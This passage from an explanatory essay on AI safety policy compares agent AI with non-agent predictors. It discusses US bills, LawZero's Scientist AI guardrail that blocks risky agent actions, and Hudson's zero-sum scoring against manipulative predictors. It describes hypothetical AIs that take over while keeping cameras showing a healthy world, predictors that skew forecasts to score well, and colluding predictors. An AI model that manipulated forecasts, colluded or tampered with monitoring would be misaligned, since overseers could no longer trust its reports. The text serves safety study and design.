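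Some delays are less voluntary. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". The group's wording may be slanted, but Hashim and colleagues also describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before release.

All these sacrifices are small compared with what developers would give up under the proposal. SemiAnalysis reported that 18 months of OpenAI's improvement came from training on top of a single pre-trained model, and a developer who kept only the predictor would lose much of that improvement.

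| Cost | Size | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning at OpenAI | 2 weeks | The company's response to a security incident |
| Government review before release | 30 days | Voluntary under the executive order |
| Using only a conditioned predictor | Up to 18 months of improvement | No leading developer appears to have accepted it |

A developer still has its agent after a pause or a review, but under the proposal it would use something weaker for as long as the danger lasts.

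Companies also influence how much the law will demand of them. In October, *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and said it would arguably make dangerous releases harder to prevent legally than they already are. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The weak draft is a discouraging sign from a company that has long presented itself as willing to make sacrifices for safety, though it might reflect a guess about what Congress would pass.

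OpenAI's plans are even harder to reconcile with the proposal. In September it said that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, whose work people would have to trust. In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio's most urgent request to the companies was that they not use an untrusted AI to design the next generation. However, Hashim and colleagues report that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Shared standards would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than restraint on its own, because its competitors would have to follow them too.

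### What could a law change?

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to imposing such a limit. It is backed by two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives. The act would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. CAISI could also limit what goes into developing the models and require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

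The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Testing before internal use matters because a developer can use an agent for research without releasing it. Two rival bills, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, rely on independent organisations for testing. MONITOR would require approval before a model's release, while FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards.

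A limit on automated research would reduce how much a careful developer loses by giving up agents. In the catch-up example, a leader that gave up agents would lose a three-month lead in six months at a speed-up of two, but in 13 months if the law held every company's speed-up to 1.3. But nothing in the draft favours predictors. A company under the limit could keep its agents and have people supervise them, which would probably still be more useful than giving them up.

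The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This might push some work towards predictors, which only write text, but the damages would have to be large. If an agent had a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage, the expected liability would be $50 million, which a company might gladly pay for a faster research programme. Liability would also do little to deter the worst outcomes, because a catastrophe could destroy both the courts and the company.

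Timing is a more immediate problem. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

The text may also change. When the sponsors published an outline in November, Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking advice on it (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline included civil penalties and left states free to adopt stronger rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary transparency is not enough without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set those standards and make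 independent auditing mandatory.

American law also can't bind every competitor. Bengio told Wiblin that cutting corners can be rational for each company or country even when the result is bad for everyone. He wants a coalition of countries, initially democracies, to commit to developing advanced AI safely and sharing its benefits. Such an agreement would make it much easier to give up agents, but anyone who could get countries to agree to it might prefer to slow down AI development instead.

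### Smaller sacrifices

A developer could also keep its agents and use predictors for part of its work. Hubinger and colleagues expected people to adopt predictors gradually in this way, starting with weak ones. A weak predictor would arrive earlier, when a manipulative AI is less likely to exist, so longer predictions would be safer with it than with a later model.

Their most modest suggestion is the model that predicts one researcher's best days. They thought it could help with brainstorming, designing experiments, criticising arguments and writing code. Agents have since taken over much of the coding, but a predicted researcher might still criticise an argument in ways an agent would not. The developer would give up only a little computing power, so the model's value depends mainly on whether its criticism is any good.

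A predictor could also forecast whether a planned AI system would cause a disaster. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the model predicts the world will look ruined after the system's release, the world probably will be ruined. But a prediction that everything will look fine is much weaker evidence of safety, because a clever AI might take over and keep the cameras showing a healthy world.

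For example, suppose a planned system has a 10% chance of causing ruin. Suppose also that the predictor warns of half of all disasters and gives a false warning for 1% of safe systems.

| Forecast | Chance that the system would cause ruin |
|---|---|
| Before any forecast | 10% |
| Warning | 85% |
| No warning | 5% |

Running this test would cost very little, but acting on a warning could mean abandoning a finished system that competitors are about to match. A developer might adopt the test and then find reasons to dismiss its first warning. It would help to agree in advance who must see the forecast and what happens if it is bad.

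Hubinger and colleagues also discuss predicting a plan's effects over a few days, up to a week. A developer might use this to find arguments that would persuade competitors to delay a release or join forces. Hubinger and colleagues consider this risky even over such a short period, and warn that the model could find convincing arguments for false claims. Each strange action that people take on a model's advice also makes the world look stranger to the next model, which slightly raises the probability it assigns to a manipulative AI. This limits how unlikely the conditions in later predictions can be, so Hubinger and colleagues recommend a few actions with broad effects over many narrow ones.

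### Using a predictor to check agents

Developers could get more immediate use from a predictor that checks agents' actions before they happen. LawZero's Scientist AI programme starts with this use. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025), describes a system with no lasting goals and no built-in awareness of its own situation. It would generate theories to explain what it observes, then use them to estimate the probability that an answer is correct.

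A conditioned language model predicts what somebody would write, while Scientist AI estimates whether a statement is true. Its developers would first rewrite the training text so that, for example, a post claiming that the Earth is flat becomes a record that its author made this claim. They could enter proofs, measurements and the results of programs as facts. The model would then learn to explain why people make claims, and one possible explanation is that the claims are true. In principle, an operator could ask whether an alignment method would work without having to imagine a world where people had tested it.

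The predictor can answer a question directly or average over several explanations. For a well-trained one, both routes should give the same result, which is the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here X is the statement in question and each z is a possible explanation or circumstance. Suppose an agent wants to delete some files, and there is a 90% chance that a backup exists. Deletion has a 1% chance of harming users if there is a backup and a 60% chance if there isn't. The overall chance of harm is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%. If the predictor's direct answer were 1%, the training method would penalise the mismatch. *Latent Coherence* (2026) sets out to test whether ordinary frontier models already have this consistency. It notes that earlier studies found language models breaking even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add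 up to one.

When the predictor checks an agent's action, it compares the chance of harm if the agent acts with the chance if it doesn't. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). If an action raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. The system blocks the action if the rise exceeds a chosen threshold.

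Their safety argument requires that nothing a prediction causes after release can influence the training run that produced the predictor. The training process therefore never rewards the predictor for steering events. The argument also covers only harms that need many coordinated errors, or very large ones, because a predictor is unlikely to make such errors by accident. From these assumptions they prove a limit:

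P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that perform equally well in training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most 1 in 1,000.

The theorem doesn't supply a value for either number, though Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small. They specify what converting text into records of claims must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. The result also doesn't cover misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or harm that the available data gives no reason to expect. Something like simulation risk could remain, because the predictor might model its data as the output of a hidden strategic actor. Bengio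 and colleagues reply that serious harm would still require a rare pattern of errors.

In the Wiblin interview, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also adapt existing open models, which loses the mathematical guarantees but could quickly show whether honesty improves without a large loss of capability. These results will matter more to developers than the theorem, because Bengio believes the method might make models more capable. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would then have a strong reason to invest in the method. Bengio replied that companies didn't really understand it yet, partly because he hadn't published the mathematics.

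LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By August 2025 it had raised more than US$35 million, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (2025). In July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA (LawZero, 2026). Two months later, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) adds that the money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada. These sums are large for a safety nonprofit, but a frontier-scale model would cost billions. Most of the known money comes from philanthropists and governments, so it is little evidence of what leading developers would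 pay.

Developers would give up much less by adding a guardrail than by giving up agents, but the guardrail would still block some harmless work. Suppose that agents take 100,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the predictor wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Somebody would have to deal with about 1,000 false alarms, or the agents would have to find another way to do the work. Raising the threshold for blocking would reduce the interruptions but let more harmful actions through, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to raise it.

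LawZero plans to go beyond guardrails. Bengio told Wiblin that the world wants agents, so the next step is to build one by asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely. He believes a modified training method could keep the same kind of guarantee. If this works, developers could have safer AI without giving up agency. It would also support Hudson's view that people will turn strong predictors into agents, since even a programme built around a predictor without goals intends to do so.

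### Making predictors compete

People could also make decisions themselves and use predictors only to compare their options. This creates a conflict of interest, because a predictor scored on accuracy does better if people choose the option whose outcome is easiest to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The prediction that scores best is exactly 70%. These patients then don't get the extra care and most of them die, which is close to what the predictor said.

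Predicting each option separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. People will choose the plan with the higher predicted chance, then score the predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports the true chances, people choose plan A and the predictor's average score is −0.69. If it understates plan A's chance as 20%, people choose plan B and the average score rises to −0.56, because plan B's result is easier to predict.

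Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and make the contest zero-sum. With two, each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the other's:

score₁ = s(p₁, outcome) − s(p₂, outcome)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two predictions for the chosen plan, and s is a proper scoring rule such as the logarithm above. Getting people to choose an easier plan no longer helps, because it raises both accuracy scores equally. People choose the plan with the most favourable prediction from either model.

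If one predictor lies about plan A and the other is honest, people still choose plan A. The liar's average accuracy is −0.92 and its rival's is −0.69, so the liar loses by 0.22. If both tell the same lie, people choose plan B and each scores zero, but either one could gain 0.22 by telling the truth about plan A. Hudson proves that, in any equilibrium, people choose the plan they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. Zero-sum competition is the only symmetric scoring rule that achieves this. Symmetric rules don't require people to specify how much they value each outcome.

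The extra resources required are modest. A developer would need a second predictor, but wouldn't have to compare every plan separately. Hudson's search method splits the options in half, has the predictors compare the halves, and repeats this with the better half, so finding the best of 1,000 plans takes about ten rounds. In toy experiments, zero-sum training improved the accuracy of predictions and the resulting decisions. It also removed manipulation a model had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than only taking away the incentive for it.

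The main theorem assumes both predictors have the true probabilities, which real models won't. It also assumes they optimize only their scores, so two models that shared some other goal might still cooperate. Tampered cameras also remain a problem. But a developer could use competing predictors for ordinary decisions, such as which experiment to fund or whether to delay a release, and keep its agents.
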